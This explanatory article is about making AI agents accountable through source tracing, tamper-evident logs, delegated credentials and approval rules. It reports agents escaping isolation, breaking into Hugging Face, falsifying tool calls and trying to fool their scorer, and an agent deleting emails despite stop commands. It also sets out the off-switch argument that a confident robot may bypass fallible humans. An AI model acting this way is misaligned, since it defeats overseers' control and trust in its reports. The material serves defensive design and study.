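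The assistants had improved somewhat. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37%. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish repetition of the study gave similar results to the international one. The answers are now more than a year old, so the rates for particular products have probably changed.

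A smaller test produced a worse result. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's main news in Québec and required a link for each item. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 links led to an article, and 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. Roy was the only judge, and local news may be harder to find than the information other studies asked for.

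### Where the chain of sources breaks

Each time an agent summarises, it can lose a fact or the link to its source. Hirsch and colleagues tested this by comparing what each part of a research system wrote with what it had received. In MS-Agent, summaries of single web pages had mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the pages from a search together, and 62% of its sentences had mistakes. These mistakes include missing citations as well as invented facts, and the two systems use different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the system's own internal notes instead of web pages, so readers had no source to look up.

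Published sources also cite summaries. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer attributed one claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The EBU and BBC found that the page credited "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled *Le Monde* article. A reader without a subscription couldn't find out who had originally made the claim.

Memory between sessions can break the chain in a similar way. Many agents save notes for later tasks. If the accounts agent saves the supplier's new account number but not the e-mail it came from, the number will look like an established fact when the agent reads its notes next month. Any citation it then gives will lead only to the note. To prevent this, the harness has to save the number with its source, the date and any doubt about it.

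Web pages also change or disappear. In Rao and colleagues' study, about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent pointed to pages that had once existed. A page that still opens can be more misleading, because somebody may have corrected or rewritten it since the agent read it. The reader may then think the agent invented a claim that it copied accurately, or may not notice that the evidence is gone.

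Machine-written pages make it hard to tell how many independent sources a claim has. Suppose a website uses a model to compile a directory of companies and copies a wrong address from another site. An agent that finds both pages has two citations for the address, both from the same origin. If a third site then copies the agent's report, the next agent finds three citations. Counting links or checking that each page supports the claim won't reveal the shared origin. Someone has to find out where each page got its information, which many pages don't disclose.

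### What the remedies can catch

Readers catch few errors in an agent's answers because few of them check the sources. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). The harness therefore has to do some of the checking before anyone reads the answer.

One simple remedy is to make the model quote the exact words it relies on. Ordinary code can then check that the words appear in the source. This would catch the quotation in Gemini's answer about Musk, which differed slightly from Radio France's transcript. Quotation also seems to help research agents. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researcher's notes in AI-Q with excerpts from the cited pages, precision rose from 88% to 94% and recall from 65% to 70%. The gain in recall is only slightly larger than the margin of error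 of each figure, so it could be due to chance. An instruction not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much.

An exact quotation can still mislead. Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France programme as if it were news, and comparing the quotation with the original wording would not reveal the error.

To deal with pages that change, the harness saves a dated copy of each page as the agent read it, and the citation links to both the copy and the live page. Hirsch and colleagues did this in their evaluation, partly because websites block some programs that try to fetch a page again. But a stored copy only proves what the page contained on that day, and it doesn't help an outsider, such as the supplier, who can't access the company's files.

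Automatic link checks work well for the narrow problem of broken links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and distinguishes pages that have disappeared from addresses that probably never existed. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. A model may also replace a dead link with any working page on the topic, which makes the citation look better but may make it less faithful.

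Automated support checks go further by comparing each claim with the content of its source. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that splits a medical answer into single facts and checks each one against source documents. This method improved the answers, especially those of smaller models. The study also cites a randomised trial in which doctors trusted recommendations substantially more when each claim had its own link to a guideline. This added trust is only a benefit if the links are right, and the checker can be wrong. Hirsch and colleagues built one that agreed with human judges on 76% of 50 sentences. A support check also can't establish faithfulness, because it compares the statement with the source and not with what the model did.

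A developer can also restrict the agent to sources that people have vetted. ChatEurope (2026), a news project run by European media organisations, has a chatbot that answers only from its partners' articles and links to them. It received almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. The team reports that the approach works when the articles contain the answer, but that many users want advice on their own situation, which news articles can't give. Even with vetted articles, the team had to work to keep the model from using its general knowledge, and its first model left out details. The report is the project's own account and includes no error rate.

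The accounts agent can't restrict itself in this way, because it has to read e-mails from outside the company. Its statement that the supplier has changed its bank details passes every check described here, even though the e-mail it came from is false. The agent did take the number from the e-mail, the quotation is exact, the stored copy is unchanged and the e-mail fully supports the statement, so the citation is both correct and faithful.

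A call to the supplier's old telephone number could still catch the fraud, because the criminal doesn't control that number. Requiring a second source would not be enough by itself. The forged invoice and the note in the agent's memory contain the same account number, but both trace back to the criminal.

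## Can an agent's actions be reconstructed afterwards?

When the real supplier complains, the company can tell that the account number came from a false e-mail. It still has to find out what the agent did with the number and who allowed it. Asking the agent doesn't help much, since a model can write a plausible description of its past actions whether or not it has any record of them. The company needs a trace that the harness wrote while the agent was acting.

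### The record of one payment

A usable trace gives each action its own identifier and stores everything about the action under it. For the 4,800-euro payment, the record might look like this (the identifiers, versions and job titles are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action identifier | ACT-58213 |
| Time | Request 09:15:04, result 09:15:06 |
| Task and person behind it | "Pay this week's invoices"; accounts manager |
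| Agent and versions | Accounts agent; harness 3.2; exact version of the model |
| Tool and arguments | `pay_supplier`; INV-2207; the account number in the e-mail; 4,800; EUR |
| Source of the account number | E-mail M-90417, open at 09:14; differs from the supplier file |
| Rule that allowed the payment | Standing rule 7, version 2: "pay any invoice up to 5,000 euros that matches an order"; author: head of finance |
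| Approver | None; rule 7 requires no approval |
| Result | The bank accepted the payment; reference B-7731 |

An auditor can see from this that nobody looked at the payment and that the rule that allowed it did not cover changes of account. The approver field has to contain the word "none", because an empty field could also mean that the harness lost the name. The record also needs the rule's version number. Suppose the head of finance adds "and only to accounts in the supplier file" the next day. Without the version number, an auditor who looks up rule 7 will conclude that the agent broke it. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a trace can contain the tool calls but not the version of the policy that allowed them.

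The harness should write one entry before it sends a payment request and another when the result arrives. If it wrote only the second entry and crashed before doing so, the money would be gone and the trace would have no record of it.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, require an agent's records to cover at least changes in its state, its activity, its decisions and escalations, and what people did when it involved them. Their sample log comes from an agent that drafts customer-service e-mails. It names the model and includes the approval rule, which is to ask the person who started the task once the e-mail is written. A model checked whether the e-mail had been written, and the log records the reason for its answer. Cheng and colleagues present the log as an illustration and did not evaluate it.

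Several programs usually handle one payment, so their records have to be linked. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, gives each task one trace number. Each step's record contains its own number and that of the step that started it. The standard's conventions for generative AI add common names for the model, the agent, the tool and the tool call. In the 2025 versions, which were still under development, recording a tool's arguments and results was optional because they can contain sensitive data. Those versions also had no standard field for an approver. A company that simply switches this monitoring on may therefore learn how long the payment call took but not which account received the money.

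### Who was acting?

The record names an agent and a person, but the payment server needs proof that the agent is acting for that person. A delegated credential provides it:

1. The accounts manager logs in to the company's identity system and allows the agent to pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros until the evening.
2. The identity system issues a token, a small signed file that contains her name, the agent's name, the limit and the expiry time.
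3. The harness attaches the token to the payment request.
4. The payment server checks the signature, the limit and the time, and writes both names in its own log.

OAuth, the standard MCP already uses to grant limited access, has had an extension called token exchange since 2020. In the token, the `sub` field identifies the person and the `act` field identifies whoever is acting for her.

Letting the agent log in with the manager's own account is simpler, but the server then records the agent's 4,800-euro payment at 9:15 as hers, even if she was in a meeting. She can't easily prove that the agent made it, and she could also blame the agent for a payment she made herself. The agent also gets all her permissions, and the company can't withdraw its access without locking her out.

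Similar problems arise when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the accounts agent hands bank transfers to a second agent. If the token names only the second agent, the server's log no longer leads back to the accounts agent or the manager. Token exchange allows the `act` field to list earlier agents, so the log can show the whole chain. But under the standard, the server must ignore these earlier names when it decides whether to allow a request. If the accounts agent may pay up to 5,000 euros and the transfer agent up to 50,000, the identity system has to carry the lower limit over into the new token. Otherwise the accounts agent can exceed its limit by asking the transfer agent to pay.

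Even a correct token proves only that the manager gave the agent certain powers. She wanted the supplier paid, but the token doesn't show whether she would have wanted this account paid.

### Making changes to the log visible

An employee who has made an expensive mistake, or a criminal who has got into the system, may want to alter the trace. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can construct a second text with the same hash. In a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

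hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

Here H is the hash function. For the accounts agent, three entries might look like this, with short invented hashes:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened e-mail M-90417 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Paid 4,800 euros to the account in the e-mail | 7c1e | b409 |
| 3 | Reported "paid and reconciled" | b409 | 52fa |

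Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to show the supplier's old account. A checking program recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets e81d. Entry 3 still contains the original hash, b409, so the two don't match. Deleting entry 2 would also be detected, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e rather than b409.

However, an employee with full access to the log can recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards, and the chain will look sound again. The company therefore has to put the latest hash somewhere the employee can't change it, for instance by sending it to the auditor every hour. A rewritten chain would not match the auditor's copy. The employee could still change anything the harness wrote since the last copy without being detected.

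A hash chain can't show that the harness failed to write an entry or wrote a false one. If the payment had bypassed the logging, the agent's report would directly follow the opened e-mail in the chain, and every hash would be correct. To find a missing entry, someone has to compare the log with a record that another party keeps. Here, the bank statement would show a payment with no matching entry. The company can also set the payment server to refuse any request that doesn't include the identifier of an existing log entry.

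### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct the actions of a very large number of agents, some of which had tampered with their own records. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

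No identifier linked the two companies' records. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI reports that it discovered the connection on 20 July, after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

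*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed the agents' actions. Logs on a computer that the agents had used allowed the company to recover about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and written reasoning of one agent. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

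Because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, the investigators could estimate how much was missing. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When it looked for the agents that wrote some 300 messages about the attack, it found only 25% of them in those transcripts. It then supplied a much fuller set, in which the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact tool call that wrote them, and six more to an agent. With only the first set, they would have had the messages about the attack but not the transcripts of the agents that wrote most of them. Without the board, they might not have noticed that those transcripts were missing.

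Some uncertainty remained, partly because the records lacked basic fields. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, so the order of closely spaced events is sometimes uncertain. The agents also signed their messages with names they had invented, such as PHASEONE10841, and until their third visit the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project. Some transcripts stopped early, and others lost activity when the agents' computing environments reset. METR thinks it has a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

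In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript shows a command or result that differs from what actually happened. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two may be describing different logs, but neither report resolves this. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were false from the start. The agent must not be able to tamper with the part of the harness that records what actually ran.

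The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models again in similar situations. At OpenAI, METR's team spoke to nine researchers but could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its decisions about the text.

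Good records are of little use if nobody acts on them. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced unusual network activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. Shi and DiFranzo argue more generally that a log can be evidence when someone has to answer for an action, but can't replace the procedure that makes them answer.

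### Does the model's reasoning belong in the record?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Cheng and colleagues propose storing this reasoning with each decision. In the Hugging Face incident, the reasoning suggested a different motive than the actions did. Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to their tasks. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thinks most of them mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, this was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts.

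These figures are rough, because a model classified the motives and METR had no time to check its work carefully. OpenAI had access to the same reasoning and still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Reading the agents' reasoning therefore narrowed the possible explanations but did not establish the motive.

The reasoning also helped expose the falsified tool calls, since some agents wrote openly that a test had worked. METR searched for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of any. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is a developer's claim made in hindsight, but it fits how openly the agents wrote about their plans.

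Future models' reasoning may reveal less about their actions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, the degree to which a reader can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. A company that relied on reasoning to explain its agent's payments could lose some of that evidence by switching to a newer model. The recorded arguments and results of the agent's tool calls would remain as useful as before.

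When the agent's reasoning is available, it makes sense to keep it, but in a separate field marked as the model's own statement. Suppose the accounts agent wrote "the supplier has confirmed its new details" before it paid. The trace shows no call or message to the supplier, so the auditor can see that nobody confirmed the details independently of the e-mail. The sentence suggests that the agent treated the e-mail itself as confirmation. Without the rest of the trace, the auditor might conclude from the same sentence that someone had called the supplier.

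### Privacy, surveillance and volume

Jenkins and colleagues point out that traceability can undermine the privacy it is meant to protect. A hospital must be able to audit a medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. The accounts agent's trace contains suppliers' e-mails and bank details, and anyone who breaks into the log gets them all.

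Suggested solutions include setting access levels by role, showing each person only the relevant part of a record, and deleting routine data sooner than evidence. The accounts company could let its auditor see the whole record but show the supplier only the payment that concerns it.

Removing an e-mail from a hash-chained log would break the chain, so the company can store the e-mail elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. It can then delete the e-mail once the legal retention period is over. For short data such as an account number, it should add a random value before computing the hash, because otherwise someone could hash likely numbers until one matched. It then deletes the random value along with the number.

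The trace also records what staff do. It shows how many payments the accounts manager approved, how long each approval took her and what she refused, so her employer could use it to measure her performance. Shi and DiFranzo cite research finding that keeping records for accountability can change how people work, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. The company could promise to use the trace only for investigating incidents and log everyone who opens it. But it can't leave out the approval times, because a one-second approval is evidence that the manager didn't read the request. Jenkins and colleagues would judge any such arrangement by whether people can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. They present this as a task for research, so there is little evidence yet on how well it works.

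Another objection is that nobody can read so much material. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language-model agents to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events. METR's transcripts were often millions of tokens long, and its team used about $400,000 worth of free credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, analyse them. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR considers it unreliable but says that the team could not have completed the investigation in the time available without it.

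A company with an accounts agent will rarely need anything like this, provided its trace has the right fields. Ordinary code can list every payment that has no approver and went to an account different from the one in the supplier file. That search takes very little compute and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. It would have found the 4,800-euro payment within seconds, but only if someone had set up the harness beforehand to record where account numbers come from.

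## When should an agent stop and ask permission?

An approval prompt can stop a payment before the money leaves, while a trace only helps the company afterwards. But the company bought the agent to save the accounts manager time, so it has to work out which actions are worth asking her about.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a simple game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth *u* to the person, where *u* is positive if the action helps her and negative if it harms her. The robot aims to do what is best for her but doesn't know *u*, only how likely each value is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it.

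A robot that decides alone acts if the average value, E[*u*], is above zero and otherwise does nothing, so it can expect max(E[*u*], 0). If it waits and the person judges correctly, she allows the action only when *u* is positive, which is worth E[max(*u*, 0)] on average. The gain from waiting is the difference:

gain = E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0)

Suppose paying an invoice gains a company 100 euros if the account is genuine and loses it 4,800 euros if the account is a criminal's. If the chance of fraud is 1%, paying at once is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 4,800 = 51 euros on average. Waiting for a manager who spots every fraud is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99 euros, which is 48 euros more because she prevents the expected loss from fraud. If the chance of fraud is 5%, paying at once loses 145 euros on average, so an agent deciding alone would leave the invoice unpaid. Waiting is then worth 95 euros,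 because the manager approves the genuine payments.

The gain is never negative. Since max(*u*, 0) is always at least as large as both *u* and zero, its average is at least as large as both E[*u*] and zero. The gain is zero only if the robot already knows whether the action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision theory result that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

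The argument fails if the person makes mistakes. If she allows an action of value *u* with probability π(*u*), waiting is worth E[π(*u*)·*u*], which can be less than the robot would achieve alone. Suppose the manager catches only 10% of frauds and wrongly refuses 10% of genuine payments. With a 1% chance of fraud, waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.01 × 0.9 × 4,800 = 45.9 euros, compared with 51 euros for paying at once. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

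For a robot whose beliefs about *u* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that shows what the gain depends on:

gain = σ²·E[π′(*u*)] − |μ|·P(the person overrides the robot's best guess)

Here π′(*u*) measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action when its value rises slightly. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions follow the true value closely. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overrode it at random. A robot that is nearly certain it is right therefore has a reason to bypass a person who sometimes makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

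A robot made as uncertain as possible would be of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

A language model doesn't calculate any of this before it pays an invoice, and nobody can be sure that its objectives match the company's. The game is more useful to the people who configure the harness, since they can decide when the agent has to wait. But the game doesn't account for the time a person spends answering a real prompt.

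### The price of a prompt

To include that burden, let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *H* the harm it would do and *B* its benefit if harmless. The reviewer catches a share *h* of harmful actions and wrongly refuses a share *r* of harmless ones. Each prompt adds a burden *c*, mostly the reviewer's time and the delay.

Without a prompt, the company can expect (1 − *p*)·*B* − *p*·*H*. With one, it can expect (1 − *p*)·(1 − *r*)·*B* − *p*·(1 − *h*)·*H* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second shows that asking is worthwhile when

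*p*·*h*·*H* > (1 − *p*)·*r*·*B* + *c*

The left side is the harm the reviewer can be expected to prevent. The right side is the benefit lost when the reviewer wrongly refuses, plus the burden of the prompt.

The next table uses illustrative values: a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 euros of harm, and a cost of 0.50 euros per prompt, equal to one minute of work at 30 euros an hour. It also assumes that the reviewer never refuses a harmless action.

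| Share of harmful actions caught (*h*) | Harm prevented per prompt | Net gain per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 euros | 9.50 euros |
| 0.136 | 1.36 euros | 0.86 euros |
| 0.05 | 0.50 euros | 0 |

Even a reviewer who misses more than six in seven harmful actions is worth asking here, because a prompt costs so little compared with the harm. But if she also refused 2% of harmless actions worth 50 euros each, those refusals would cost about 1 euro per prompt and turn the gain of 0.86 euros into a loss of 0.14 euros. The real cost may be lower, since a wrongly refused payment often just goes out a day late.

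The rule also treats *h* as fixed, but *h* depends on what the prompt shows and probably on how many prompts the reviewer has already answered. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes users who get so many prompts that they turn into "OK-button machines". Unnecessary prompts can therefore make necessary ones less effective, and this harm is easy to leave out of *c*.

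For the accounts agent, the chance of harm matters as much as the amount, but a 5,000-euro limit is based only on the amount. Suppose the agent is about to pay 4,800 euros into an account the company has used for years, and the chance of fraud is 1 in 100,000. A reviewer who caught every fraud would prevent about 5 cents of expected loss, which is less than the prompt costs. If the account details instead arrived by e-mail this week and the chance of fraud is 1 in 100, she would prevent 48 euros of expected loss, and the prompt would pay for itself even if she caught only one fraud in 50.

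### Where systems draw the line

Nobody knows the chance of harm for a single payment, so systems decide when to ask using features that a program can check. The simplest is the type of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) groups tools by consequences that non-technical people can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

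Someone then has to find out what each tool can do, which may not be clear from its name. Yan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, classify 100 tools from their descriptions. It agreed with human annotators on the main type of action for 90% of the tools, but on the full set of types for only 69%. The tools were deliberately chosen to include ambiguous ones, so the model may do better on ordinary tools.

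Ordinary code can easily enforce spending limits. The company needs a limit on the total for each day or task as well as on each payment, because an agent limited to 5,000 euros per payment could still make ten payments of 4,800 euros.

Whether an agent should ask permission also depends on the recipient. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes how Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to his text messages. He says it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. A rule that let the agent message only Boyd without asking would have prevented unapproved messages to everyone else, but he would still have needed a limit on the number of messages. The equivalent rule for payments is that the agent must ask before paying an account that isn't in the supplier file.

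*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do. By this standard, the accounts agent could freely draft an e-mail to a supplier but would have to ask before sending it. Some actions are easier to undo than others, and some can be undone only for a limited time. A deleted e-mail, for example, may be recoverable only until the mail program empties its trash folder after 30 days.

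Overreach, when an agent's action departs from the request, is the hardest thing to check for. Suppose the manager asks the agent to pay this week's invoices, and it also cancels an order that looks like a duplicate. Cancelling orders may be a permitted type of action, the sum may be small and the supplier may be willing to reinstate the order, but nobody asked for the cancellation. To notice this, a program would have to understand the request. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no automatic check for overreach in any of the 21 agent products they examined. This is starting to change, since Claude Code now has a mode in which a model reviews actions in the user's place.

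### Allow, ask and never

Most harnesses let people turn these features into standing rules that allow an action, require a prompt or forbid the action. When two rules cover the same action, the result depends on the order in which the harness checks them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first checks the rules that forbid, then those that ask, then those that allow, and applies the first match. Docker's agent software checks the rules that allow before those that ask.

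Suppose the accounts company keeps its standing rule allowing payments up to 5,000 euros and adds one that requires a prompt for any account less than 30 days old. The fraudulent payment matches both rules. Claude Code applies the prompt rule first, so the manager is asked. Docker applies the allow rule first, so the payment goes through. It would also go through under Huang and Zhou's design, which checks allow rules before involving a person. A company that copied its rules unchanged from one product to another could therefore lose this protection.

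People seem reluctant to use standing rules to settle an agent's decisions in advance. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. One group first set a rule for each of the four consequences, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

This group got an average of 10.9 prompts each, compared with 18 for people who had to approve every action, but it did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules. Most of the overreach that went through in this group did so because a participant approved it when asked. The study was a simulation with nothing at stake, and people may decide more firmly when their own money is involved. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and its protection depends on the person who answers the prompt.

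A rule can also miss a forbidden action if the agent does it another way. In Anthropic's documentation, a rule forbids `git push`, a command that uploads code, but doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that have to hold, which the operating system enforces however the command is written. At the accounts company, a rule about the `pay_supplier` tool wouldn't prevent payments if the agent could also log in to the bank's website, so the company would have to keep the bank password from the agent as well.

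Organisations may also want to stop staff from loosening the rules. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, users cannot allow an action that their organisation has centrally forbidden.

### Plans and separate channels

A person can approve a whole plan instead of approving actions one at a time. The agent first gathers information with read-only tools, then lists what it intends to do. Once the person agrees, the harness gives the agent the tools for making changes. A manager can then review 20 payments with one interruption instead of 20, and can see how the payments are related, for example that two are for the same invoice.

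A plan only helps if it contains the facts that matter. A plan that reads only "Pay 20 invoices, total 61,000 euros" would hide the changed account, as the standing rule did. Wang and colleagues also point out that agents have to revise their plans as they learn more, so nobody can specify every permission in advance. If the agent reads the false e-mail after the manager has approved the plan, the harness has to treat the new account number as a change and ask for approval again.

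How the approval reaches the harness also matters. If the manager approves by typing "yes" in the same conversation that contains suppliers' e-mails, a criminal can write "the manager has approved this payment" in an e-mail, and the model may believe it. A separate authenticated channel avoids this. In a post for Yubico, a maker of hardware security keys, Naveen Kaul of IBM and his co-author describe a scheme that lets agents act alone in most cases but requires cryptographic proof of a person's approval when the stakes are high. The website Claw Times explains the steps:

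1. The agent attempts a high-risk action, such as a large transfer.
2. An identity service sends a request directly to the approver, outside the agent's conversation.
3. The approver taps a physical key, which proves that she made the decision.

The model cannot imitate the tap of the manager's key by writing text. The scheme comes from companies that sell its components. It proves only who approved the action, and the manager can still tap her key without reading the request.

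### "Confirm before acting"

A case in February 2026 showed what can happen when an instruction is the only safeguard. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was running the agent OpenClaw on a computer at home. According to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, she had tried it on a test inbox for weeks without trouble before giving it her real one.

According to Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told the agent to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a conversation that no longer fits into the model's input. Yue says her instruction got lost in the process.

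The agent then began deleting e-mails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked from her phone what it was doing, then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended the running programs there.

Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, puts the number of e-mails in the hundreds. In the screenshot Willison describes, the agent's commands targeted everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of e-mails to keep.

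Compaction is Yue's own explanation for what happened, and one case can't show how often this occurs. Even without compaction, a model can fail to follow an instruction that is still in the conversation. A harness that enforced the same condition would have kept it outside the conversation, where compaction couldn't erase it. When the model requested a deletion, the harness would have checked for Yue's approval, found none and refused to run the command.

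Claude Code's rules forbidding an action apply even in the mode that skips approval prompts, according to Anthropic's description of how it checks each tool call.

Many products don't clearly separate rules from instructions. Wang and colleagues count 14 of the 21 products they studied as letting users write policies, but note that products tend to use plain-language policies that the model itself has to follow. They consider this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". That seems too harsh, since models follow most instructions most of the time, and users can express wishes in an instruction that no rule could capture. Yue's instruction apparently worked for weeks. But when one failure can empty an inbox or a bank account, the company also needs a rule in the harness.

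### What exactly did she approve?

Even an enforced prompt can fail if the action that runs differs from the one approved. Suppose the manager sees "Pay INV-2207, 4,800 euros, to the account in the supplier file" and approves. The harness records that she approved paying INV-2207. The bank's server then times out. The agent has since read the false e-mail, so when it prepares the payment again, it enters the new account number. If the harness checks only the invoice number, it will find her approval and send the money to the criminal.

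To prevent this, the harness has to bind the approval to the exact call. It fixes the tool and all its arguments before showing them to the manager, and stores a hash of them with her answer. Just before the payment runs, it computes the hash again and blocks the payment if the two hashes differ. The approval should also expire, and it should work only once so that the agent can't reuse it to pay the same invoice twice.

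The effect of an approved action can change even if its arguments stay the same. If the manager approves the upload of a file called `payments-friday.xml` to the bank, the agent can still change the account numbers in the file without changing its name. OpenClaw's documentation addresses the same problem for programs that an agent runs on another computer. An approval covers the exact command, the folder it runs in and, where possible, the file it runs. If that file changes after the approval, OpenClaw won't run it. The documentation describes this protection as best-effort, because a program can load other files that the check doesn't cover.

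Approvals can also cover less or more than the person intended. In Claude Code, a user can add a comment when approving an action, but the program runs the action before passing on the comment. A manager who approved a payment with the comment "but call the supplier first" would have approved it unconditionally. Claude Code also offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which for some commands creates a standing rule for future sessions. It shows this option only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow.

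### How often agents pause on their own

Agents also stop to ask when no rule requires it. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, the model stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

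This pattern roughly matches the advice drawn from the off-switch game, since a model is probably less certain on harder tasks. But Anthropic admits that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The study's count leaves out the times when Claude should have paused but didn't. For instance, the accounts agent might have no doubts about the e-mail with the new bank details, and so wouldn't ask.

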